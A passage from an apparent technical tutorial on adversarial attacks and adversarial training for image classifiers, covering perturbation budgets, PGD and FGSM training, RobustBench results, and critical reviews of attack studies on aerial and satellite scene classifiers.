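The step size and the valid pixel range must also be converted. With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.225, black becomes −0.4/0.225 = −1.78 and white becomes 0.6/0.225 = 2.67. A tester who clips the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 raises every pixel value below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowers every value above 0.625 to 0.625. These changes can be many times larger than ε, so the mistake makes the attack look stronger than it is.

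Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) handle the budget properly in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, where they attack models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and map what has changed. They define ε on the original 0-to-1 scale, then use each dataset's mean and standard deviation to convert both the budget and the valid range before the attack begins. After every step, they project the image back into the converted budget and range.

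Another solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, and backpropagation accounts for the division by σ. The direction of each L∞ step stays the same, because dividing a derivative by a positive number does not change its sign. The direction of an L2 step can change, because each channel usually has its own standard deviation, which makes an L2 ball in normalised space an ellipsoid in pixel space.

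### What a paper has to state

Some papers on attacks against aerial-scene classifiers give no ε, and a number without further details is little better. Papernot and colleagues ask users of the cleverhans library to report its version number, the attack, its settings and how they prepared the data. Their example sentence gives the version, "fgsm with eps of 0.3" and an accuracy, but omits the pixel scale and whether the attack clipped its results.

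For someone else to use an ε, the paper has to give:

- **The norm.** An L2 budget of 0.3 on MNIST is a faint change, while an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change 28 times as long.
- **The pixel scale**, and whether ε applies before or after normalisation. If it applies after, readers also need the standard deviations.
- **Clipping**, including the valid range and whether the attack enforces it after every step or only at the end.
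- **The step size, number of steps and restarts**, with the step size in the same units as ε, and the kind of starting point. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps, and treating the attack as unfinished if the success rate rises.
- **The file format**, and in particular whether the tester rounded the attacked images to 8 bits before classifying them.

A success curve over several budgets needs the same details, plus a note on whether the step size changed with ε.

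Yu and colleagues report an L∞ budget of 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale and ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 from a random start. A reader can work out from these numbers that the attack had enough reach to use its full budget, because the steps can cover up to 5/255 in total and the range allowed for each pixel value is at most 4/255 wide.

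## Training on attacked images

A defender can use the same attacks to train a network. In adversarial training, the training program uses the network's current weights to compute a new attack on each picture every time the picture is used, then trains the network on the attacked version. The defender therefore also has to choose an ε, which affects which attacks the trained network withstands and how many ordinary pictures it gets wrong.

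### A maximisation inside a minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing a picture within the budget. If this maximum falls below ln 2 (about 0.69) for a picture, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that picture. In practice, training estimates the maximum with PGD, which may miss it, so a low training loss does not guarantee that attacks will fail.

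For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact answer. Label the classes $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and write the margin as $m = y(w\cdot x+b)$. The ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The best attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training minimises the average of

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula in 2014. (Their printed version also multiplies the penalty by $y$, which gives it the wrong sign for one of the two classes.) For the three-pixel harbour classifier, with a margin of 0.706 and an L1 norm of 50, the formula gives a loss of 1.21 at ε = 8/255, the same loss that the FGSM step produced.

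The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, but its effect fades on images that are already far from the boundary, while weight decay keeps applying. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on its training set.

### One training step and its cost

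A training step with PGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few PGD steps on each picture, from a random start.
3. Feed the attacked pictures to the network with their original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and throw the attacked pictures away.

The worst δ changes with the weights, so it isn't obvious that step 4 lowers the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, however, the ordinary weight gradient at the worst δ is also a correct gradient for the maximum loss. In the linear case, differentiating the formula above gives exactly the ordinary gradient at the picture FGSM produces. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a true maximum. Networks with ReLU units don't have a smooth loss, and PGD doesn't ensure a true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found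 that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

Nearly all of the extra computation comes from step 2. As a rough count, suppose a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, one for the derivatives with respect to the weights and one for the derivatives passed back towards the pixels. An ordinary training step then takes three units. An attack step takes two, because it can skip the weight derivatives. Seven PGD steps and a weight update take 17 units, nearly six times as much as an ordinary training step. With ten PGD steps, the total is almost eight times as much.

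*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* states that its ten-step recipe takes nine times as much compute as standard training. The recipe's loss also requires passes on the clean image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times for adversarial training in general.

### The first hardened networks

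Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, which was the only attack cheap enough at the time. They gave equal weight to the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its attacked version:

$$\tfrac12\,L(x,y) + \tfrac12\,L\big(x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\,y\big)$$

On MNIST at ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. On clean images, a larger network's error rate fell from 1.14% with ordinary training to an average of 0.78% over five adversarial training runs, so in 2014 the method seemed to make classifiers more accurate as well as more robust.

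Those networks had faced only a single-step attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and tested with longer PGD runs.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy after PGD training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| PGD-trained network under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD-trained network under the strongest PGD run | 89.3% | 45.8% |

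The digit classifier became robust while losing almost no accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network lost eight points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

Network size mattered a great deal, because a robust classifier has to give one label to the whole box around each training picture, and a boundary that goes around boxes is more complicated than one that only separates points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks this way, the networks assigned every picture to one class, although they could learn the digits well from clean pictures.

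### Current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures the accuracy of robust models under AutoAttack and lists a lower figure if a stronger attack has since produced one. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries at a perturbation size of 8/255. WideResNets are a family of image networks, and the first number in each name is the depth and the second is the width.

| Network | Year | Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
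|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | – | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
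| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy differs by more than 13 points among the four rows with the same architecture. The training recipes also differed, but most of the gain probably came from the added images. The 2023 network did better than the 2021 one with half as many synthetic images, which came from a better generator.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* trained the record-holding network, which has about 365 million weights, judging by the sizes the paper gives for slightly shallower versions. Training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations on images 32 pixels square. The same paper fitted curves to many smaller training runs and predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network and the dataset. Matching human accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about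 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. This is a very long extrapolation, and I would not rely on the exact number, but it suggests that scale alone is a poor plan.

A network called MeanSparse scored higher under standard AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack that used BPDA to get past its extra layer lowered the score to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second.

On ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong networks, all trained with three-step PGD at that budget and tested on the same 1,000 images.

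| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the top ImageNet entry on RobustBench is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, and that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. The robust accuracy was measured with plain AutoAttack, which overestimated MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two percentage points.

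Wang and colleagues reported a much better result outside that ranking, 71.0% under AutoAttack. Their model was a vision transformer with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training with a one-step attack on pictures shrunk to 112 pixels a side, then finished with a short period of training with a three-step attack on full-size pictures. On a smaller network, shrinking the pictures cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

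These networks still don't classify the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### How the training budget shapes the curve

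Adversarial training teaches a network to resist changes up to the training ε, but not larger ones, so accuracy tends to hold up to that value and fall beyond it. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other values of ε and found that accuracy was as good or better below the training ε, and that on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after 0.3. The accuracy of Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network similarly collapsed at twice its training ε. Testing such a network at exactly the training ε therefore gives the most favorable picture of its robustness.

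Training with a larger perturbation budget means that accuracy drops only at larger perturbations, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained networks at several budgets on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The budgets are most likely L2 norms on the 0-to-1 scale. If so, the largest, 3, amounts to about two grey levels per pixel value in a 224×224 image. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, with the attack success rate calculated from the two accuracies.

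| Training ε | Test ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 79.00% | 45.92% | 41.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 79.28% | 73.60% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.16% | 68.44% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 74.30% | 60.86% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 69.88% | 47.54% | 32.0% |

At the smallest perturbation size, training on attacked images cut the attack success rate by more than 30 points without reducing clean accuracy. By ε = 3, the network had lost nine points of clean accuracy. Over the same range, a DenseNet-161 lost seven points and a VGG-16 lost 16, so the loss depends on the architecture as well as on ε.

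Bunzel compared robust networks across RobustBench with published results for ordinary networks of the same architecture to estimate the loss of clean accuracy. The average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. For CIFAR-10 networks trained for an L2 budget of 0.5, it was only 4.0 points. The ordinary networks came from different sources with different training recipes, so these figures are approximate.

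Some theorists argue that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent, because a feature can help on clean images but become useless once an attacker can reverse it with a small change. On the leaderboard, however, the WideResNet-70-16 gained eight points of clean accuracy and over 13 points of robust accuracy at the same ε between 2020 and 2023, which suggests that much of the observed loss is avoidable.

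### When single-step training fails

Training with FGSM costs far less than training with PGD, but it can produce networks that withstand only FGSM.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported that some of their FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change carries information about the label. With a two-class linear classifier, for instance, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every picture of the first class and the reverse pattern to every picture of the second. A deep network can learn to classify pictures by such patterns instead of by what they show. The remedy is to compute the attack without the correct label, for example by using the network's prediction instead.

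The other failure is catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, often within a single pass over the data, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even jumps. The FGSM-trained network in *SORA* is an extreme example. It withstood FGSM at 5/255 but got almost every picture wrong under PGD. FGSM produces only one corner of the box around each picture, so training can lower the loss at that corner and leave it high everywhere between the picture and the corner. The loss surface becomes strongly curved, and the single gradient at the original picture no longer points toward a perturbation that fools the network.

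Mądry and colleagues had already seen FGSM-trained networks fail completely under PGD at large ε, which they attributed to label leaking. They found that at small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produce similar images, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train with. Wang and colleagues' experiments at ε = 4/255 are consistent with this. Their network trained only with one-step attacks kept 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.5% when the final stage of training used three steps.

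Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a cheap fix in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020):

1. Start from a random point in the box.
2. Take one sign step of 1.25ε, which is 10/255 for a budget of 8/255.
3. Clip the result to the box.
4. Every so often, run PGD on a few training pictures, and stop training if accuracy collapses.

RobustBench lists the small CIFAR-10 network from "Fast is better than free" at 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is less than one percentage point below that of Mądry's much larger network.

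A random start stops preventing the collapse as ε grows. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the randomness itself does little and that the random start helps mainly by making the changes smaller. If the start is uniform between −ε and ε, a step of 1.25ε carries 62.5% of the pixel values to the edge of the allowed range, and the rest stop on average at 0.625ε, so the average change is about 0.86ε. This reduction of about a seventh only postpones the collapse to a somewhat larger ε. The same paper adds a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed range, which makes single-step training usable at larger ε, though computing the penalty takes up some of the time saved.

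### Hardened classifiers for aerial scenes

Xu, Du and Zhang made the first attempt at adversarial training for aerial scene classification in 2020, alongside their study of attacks. In *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a survey with the same lead author, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) report that this training made deep networks much more resistant, but concede that it was tested only against FGSM, which they call a "naive" attack. This is a serious gap because a network that has overfitted to FGSM easily passes an FGSM test. Later groups varied the method, for example by adding unlabelled images to the training set or using a second network to generate the perturbations.

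In *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid losing accuracy on clean pictures. Their network learns scene labels from clean pictures only. A second component is trained to detect from the network's internal features whether a picture is clean or attacked, while the network is trained to make the features of clean and attacked pictures indistinguishable. A third component maximises the mutual information between early and late features, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, so that the network keeps more information about the picture.

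Training used ε = 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels, on three collections of aerial and satellite images. The table shows average accuracy on images attacked at the same ε.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Mutual-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSCN7 (7 classes) | 74.3% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| SIRI-WHU (12 classes) | 63.1% | 77.5% | 85.4% |
| UC Merced (21 classes) | 72.7% | 75.0% | 80.3% |

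Clean accuracy under the new method was 86.2%, 86.1% and 80.9%. On UC Merced, it was 1.9 points below ordinary training and 4.8 points above adversarial training. The protection failed against larger perturbations. On RSSCN7, accuracy under FGSM fell from 85.1% at ε = 0.01 to 26.7% at ε = 0.3.

The first column casts doubt on the whole table. Undefended networks kept 63% to 74% accuracy at nearly 8 grey levels, a budget at which 20 steps of PGD cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.5%. A weak attack is a more likely explanation than aerial images being harder to attack, though they might be. Li and colleagues set the "iteration step" of their PGD to 1. If this means one iteration, the attack is little more than FGSM. If it means a step size of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, every step overshoots the perturbation box and lands on one of its corners. On SIRI-WHU, accuracy fell more gradually under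 PGD than under FGSM as ε grew, which is a standard sign of a broken attack. Li and colleagues also appear to have prepared the attacked images in advance as a fixed dataset. If so, the images were not computed against the finished network, and the test was closer to a transfer attack than a white-box one.

One of their objections to ordinary adversarial training, that labelled adversarial examples are costly to obtain, is also mistaken, because an attacked picture keeps the label of the original.

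In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) argue that deliberate attacks are not a threat in most uses of aerial and satellite images, so a defence would need some other benefit to be worthwhile, such as helping networks classify images of places unlike those in the training set. They tested for this benefit on public datasets and found that robustness to attack seemed unrelated to robustness to a change of geography. Their argument is weaker for military surveillance, where someone on the ground has a motive to fool the classifier.

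## Attacks on aerial and land-use scene classifiers

Researchers have been testing since 2018 how easily ordinary scene classifiers fail, although Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues may be right that few people have a reason to fool a land-use map. According to *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), resistance to attack is still an open challenge, and the uses at risk include disaster response and military reconnaissance.

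Most of the tests use a few public datasets in which each image tile has exactly one label. The figures in the table come from *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2022), except for the last column, which is the number of pixels along one side of a tile multiplied by the width of a pixel on the ground.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Pixels | Width of one pixel | Width of a tile |
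|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 21 | 2,100 | 256 × 256 | 0.3 m | 77 m |
| AID | 30 | 10,000 | 600 × 600 | 0.5–8 m | 300 m–4.8 km |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 45 | 31,500 | 256 × 256 | 0.2–30 m | 51 m–7.7 km |
| CLRS | 25 | 15,000 | 256 × 256 | 0.26–8.85 m | 67 m–2.3 km |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 27,000 | 64 × 64 | 10 m | 640 m |

UC Merced has 100 tiles per class, all from US Geological Survey images of urban areas. AID and NWPU-RESISC45 come from Google Earth, according to *Remote Sensing Scene Classification with Masked Image Modeling (MIM)* (2023). AID has 220 to 420 tiles per class, CLRS has 600, and NWPU-RESISC45 has 700 and covers more than 100 countries and regions. Unlike the others, EuroSAT uses images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 spectral bands instead of just red, green and blue. At 10 metres per pixel, a house in EuroSAT is about one pixel wide.

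### From ImageNet to a land-use label

A hundred pictures per class are too few to train a large network well from random weights, so researchers usually start with a network that has already learned from ImageNet:

1. Download a network with its ImageNet weights.
2. Replace the last layer, which has a score for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, with one that has a score for each type of scene.
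3. Train on the labelled tiles, adjusting either the new layer alone or all the weights. This is called fine-tuning.
4. Fix the weights, compute the input gradient for each tile, and attack.

Dimitrovski and colleagues trained more than 500 models across ten architectures and 22 datasets. Fine-tuning all the weights beat training from scratch in every case, and the gain was larger on the smaller datasets. Their networks take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software resizes each tile to 256 by 256 and then crops it to the central 224 by 224.

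An attacker without the finished classifier can also fine-tune the public starting weights on the same public tiles and use the resulting network as the substitute model in a transfer attack.

Resizing affects what the attack can change. When the software enlarges a EuroSAT tile from 64 to 256 pixels a side, the central crop covers 56 by 56 of the original pixels, or 9,408 values in three colours, but the network receives 150,528 values. An attack on the network's input can change each of those values separately and so produce images that no 64-pixel file could yield. To attack the file itself, the tester has to treat resizing as the first layer of the network and backpropagate through it.

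### A patch on the ground

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, designed their attack around what an attacker could physically do. A satellite scene can be 11 kilometres across, so an attacker cannot physically change all of it by even one grey level. They therefore simulated an opaque square patch in the centre of the scene, made of flat coloured elements half a metre wide. The patch can take any colour, so the attack has no ε and is limited by the patch's size on the ground.

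Czaja and colleagues took their images from Functional Map of the World, a dataset of over a million satellite images that covers 63 types of building and land use and includes views of the same places on different dates. They kept 66 places with at least eight usable views each, and their classifier, a fine-tuned DenseNet, labelled all of these views correctly. They used gradient descent to choose patch colours that would make the network output one of four target labels: crop field, hospital, office building or park. They added two penalties to make the patch look more like the ground beneath it and follow strong edges in the scene.

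They designed each patch using either the first view or the first four views of a place, then measured its effect over the whole sequence.

| Side of patch | Views used in the design | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

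Attacks worked better with larger patches and with patches that covered more pixels. The software resizes every scene to the same number of pixels, so a 50-metre patch covers a quarter of a scene 100 metres wide but only 1% of one 500 metres wide. Attacks mostly failed on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks, which tend to need wide views. Czaja and colleagues take this as evidence that finer ground resolution helps the attacker by providing more pixels to alter.

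That is probably right, but a larger patch also hides more of the picture. The experiments included no plain grey patch for comparison, so some of the errors in the last column may be due to concealment. With the weakest patch, more than two thirds of the errors were labels the attacker had not chosen. Concealment is much less likely to explain the chosen-label column, because there is no reason to expect a blank square to make the classifier label a church as a hospital.

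The benefit of using four views may also be smaller than it appears. A patch that worked only on the views used to design it would score 12.5% on a sequence of eight views if designed on one, and 50% if designed on four. The best measured rates, 19.2% and 53.1%, are not much higher. If these rates include the design views, as the description suggests, the patches may have transferred only weakly to other dates. In one example, a patch made the network label a helipad as an office building in the first view, but the network labelled the next, nearly identical view correctly.

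### Six classifiers under FGSM and BIM

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, perturbed whole tiles with FGSM and BIM. They believed they were the first to study the subject. They fine-tuned two ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), on each of three datasets. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the correct label with confidence above 0.7 before the attack and a wrong label with confidence above 0.7 afterwards.

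The table shows the number of successes, with the printed fooling rate in brackets.

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | InceptionV1 | 71.73% | 0 (0.00%) | 13 (0.77%) |
| UC Merced | ResNet50 | 78.52% | 1,449 (86.30%) | 1,450 (86.31%) |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | InceptionV1 | 86.71% | 28 (0.37%) | 94 (11.11%) |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | ResNet50 | 89.62% | 3,608 (14.31%) | 3,608 (14.31%) |
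| CLRS | InceptionV1 | 81.17% | 56 (0.46%) | 130 (1.08%) |
| CLRS | ResNet50 | 84.24% | 1,927 (16.05%) | 1,933 (16.10%) |

Two of the printed rates are wrong. The others match the number of successes divided by the image counts in the dataset table (1,680 for UC Merced, 25,200 for NWPU-RESISC45 and 12,000 for CLRS). The same division gives 0.11% for 28 successes on NWPU-RESISC45 and 0.37% for 94. The two InceptionV1 rates were apparently swapped, with 0.11% misprinted as 11.11%. The paper's text puts InceptionV1's fooling rates below 5%, which supports this reading.

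The attacked images also included training images. UC Merced had 335 test images, but FGSM succeeded on 1,449 images, so at least 1,114 of those were training images. All six networks labelled over 99% of their training images correctly. A real attacker would normally face new images, on which a network tends to be less confident and therefore easier to fool.

Chen and colleagues call ε "a small positive integer", which suggests the 0-to-255 pixel scale, but they do not give its value or the number of BIM steps. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 14.31% is a high or low rate for the perturbation size used, or whether the two networks, which may have used different input scales, faced the same change in grey levels.

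FGSM and BIM gave nearly identical results, which is surprising because BIM usually does much better on ordinary networks. Here it added one success in 1,450 on UC Merced and none in 3,608 on NWPU-RESISC45. One possible cause is the step size. The BIM formula in the paper adds the full ε at each step, so with a single step it is the same as FGSM. Another possible cause is vanishing gradients, which would stop both attacks on the same images. A network that labels all its training images correctly could well be confident enough for its gradients to vanish on most of them. Rerunning the attacks with a margin loss would show which explanation is correct.

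The confidence rule lowers the rates further. If an attack changes "harbour" at 0.95 to "beach" at 0.65, it counts as a failure even though the classifier made a mistake. Images that the network got wrong or labelled with low confidence before the attack can't count as successes either, but they stay in the denominator. The 0.00% for InceptionV1 therefore means FGSM caused no confident errors on images that the network had labelled correctly and with high confidence, though it may still have changed some labels.

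### Do richer datasets protect a classifier?

To explain the gap between ResNet50's fooling rate on UC Merced and its rates on the two larger datasets, Chen and colleagues argued that a dataset with more images and more kinds of scene gives the network more features to rely on. A small change is then less likely to move an image across a decision boundary. With few classes, they wrote, the boundaries lie close to every class.

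InceptionV1 does not fit this explanation. FGSM fooled it least often on UC Merced, the smallest dataset, and BIM fooled it more often on CLRS than on UC Merced. Support for the explanation therefore comes from one network and three datasets, which differ in numbers of classes and images, ground resolution and geographic coverage.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the reverse order in a more recent comparison, *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*. FGSM fooled a fine-tuned ResNet50 on 43.64% of UC Merced images and 73.28% of NWPU-RESISC45 images, and seven of the eight networks they tested were fooled more often on NWPU-RESISC45. The geometric explanation is also doubtful, since an image is more likely to have a wrong class nearby among the 45 classes of NWPU-RESISC45 than among the 21 of UC Merced.

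To support their account, Chen and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other. The classes looked more separate under ResNet50 than under InceptionV1, but ResNet50 was much easier to fool. This fits poorly with the theory that nearby class boundaries cause the vulnerability. t-SNE also does not preserve distances between clusters, so classes that are far apart in the plot may not be far apart in the network's features, let alone in pixel values.

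Poor training may explain some of the difference. ResNet50 labelled 100% of the UC Merced training images correctly but only 78.52% of the test images, a larger gap than on the other two datasets. *AID* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2016) had already described results on UC Merced as saturated, and *A Discriminative Learned CNN Embedding for Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2019) lists a GoogLeNet baseline of 95.47%, compared with 71.73% for Chen's version. Chen and colleagues' classifiers for this dataset were therefore unusually weak. A large dataset could still protect a network by making it fit better, but testing that would require training the same network on differently sized samples of one dataset and attacking each resulting network at the same stated ε.

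### Targeted attacks and transfer between networks

Xu, Du and Zhang (2021; first published in 2020), in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, ran targeted and untargeted attacks on three high-resolution scene datasets, using changes too faint for a person to notice. Most of the well-known networks they tested were vulnerable and mislabeled most of the attacked images with very high confidence. In an example reproduced in the survey by Xu and colleagues, AlexNet confidently labels an attacked image of an airplane as a runway. The 2021 study also includes the early attempt at adversarial training for scenes.

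Attacks that maximise the loss can leave a classifier highly confident in a wrong label because they continue after the label changes. They keep reducing the probability of the correct class until they reach their limit on steps or perturbation size, and one of the wrong classes usually gains most of what the correct class loses. An attack that stops at the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, leaves the top two classes almost tied. Confidence therefore depends heavily on when the attack stops, and rejecting low-confidence answers gives little protection against an attack that continues past the boundary.

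Xu, Du and Zhang also studied how adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Examples made on AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, lowered the accuracy of deeper networks by varying amounts, and the deeper networks were less affected than the shallow ones. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, were less affected by examples made on neural networks.

The transfer results do not show that old or deep classifiers are safer against an attacker who has their weights. A perturbation that follows AlexNet's gradient should do the most harm to classifiers with similar gradients, and a support vector machine working on different features has little in common with AlexNet. The survey makes the same point about traditional classifiers. Biggio and colleagues had already broken support vector machines in 2013 by following the machines' own gradients.

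### Radar and extra spectral bands

Chen's group later ran a much larger experiment. *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021) covers 48 combinations of eight networks and six datasets, and uses four attacks. Every fooling rate was over 98%, including on datasets where the 2019 rates had been between 0% and 86%.

A Chinese blogger's reading notes, *《An empirical study of adversarial examples on remote sensing image scene classification》论文阅读*, list the attacks as FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed perturbation budget, so a success rate near 100% is normal for them on any undefended network, and FGSM can come close if the tester chooses ε separately for each image. A 98% success rate therefore means that nearly every image has an adversarial example, and the danger depends on the size of the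 changes, which the study measured in L2, according to the notes.

Four of the datasets are optical: UC Merced, AID, NWPU-RESISC45 and the 13-band version of EuroSAT. The other two contain synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. A radar satellite or aircraft sends out microwaves and records how strongly the ground reflects them, which works at night and through cloud. One of the two, MSTAR, shows military and other vehicles at a resolution of 0.3 metres. It is a test of target recognition, since its labels are vehicles rather than types of land. The other contains summer Sentinel-1 satellite images in 49 classes.

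Radar examples transferred well between networks, with an average fooling rate of 76.01%. The abstract does not call this a transfer rate, but it almost certainly is one, because the direct attacks all exceeded 98%. The notes quote a conclusion that radar examples pose a greater threat to other models, and the survey by Xu and colleagues also reports that they transfer better than optical ones. Transfer matters to an attacker who does not have the target model's weights. But two datasets are a small basis for a claim about radar in general, especially since one contains only close-up images of vehicles.

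Accounts of the optical results conflict on the role of feature richness. According to the abstract, the adversarial problem is less serious for images with richer feature information. But according to the notes, the paper concludes that attacked optical images "divert little from the original images" because they contain rich information, and richness correlates negatively with the L2 size of the change. If richer images need smaller changes, they are easier to attack, which is the opposite of the 2019 claim. For radar images, the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others. The notes' explanation is a loose definition of feature information, which may also account for the conflict over the optical results.

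Extra bands give the attacker more values to change. A EuroSAT tile has 12,288 values in three colours and 53,248 in all 13 bands, so at the same ε the largest possible L2 change grows by a factor of √(13/3), or about 2.1. Extra bands, like extra pixels, do not necessarily make the attack easier, because the effect depends on how the network uses them. The tester must also state the scale of ε for each band, because value ranges can differ greatly between bands.

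Hyperspectral images have many more bands, often over a hundred, and networks commonly use them to label each pixel. In the survey's example, an attack with ε = 0.04 reduced the overall accuracy of the PResNet network to 35.01%. The survey describes the threat as more serious here than for ordinary images, citing the large number of dimensions and the shortage of labelled training data, but a single example at one perturbation size can't separate the effects of the two.

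### Why the errors fall into a few classes

Successful untargeted attacks on scene classifiers rarely spread the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Chen and colleagues named this pattern attack selectivity in 2019, and *Attack Selectivity of Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies it.

The 2019 experiments used t-SNE to map ResNet50's last-layer features for the UC Merced images, then measured how far the images of each class lay from the centres of the other classes. In the cases shown, most attacked images received the label of one of the five nearest classes. Distances on a t-SNE map need to be read with caution, although the method is better suited to finding near neighbours than to measuring how far apart classes are.

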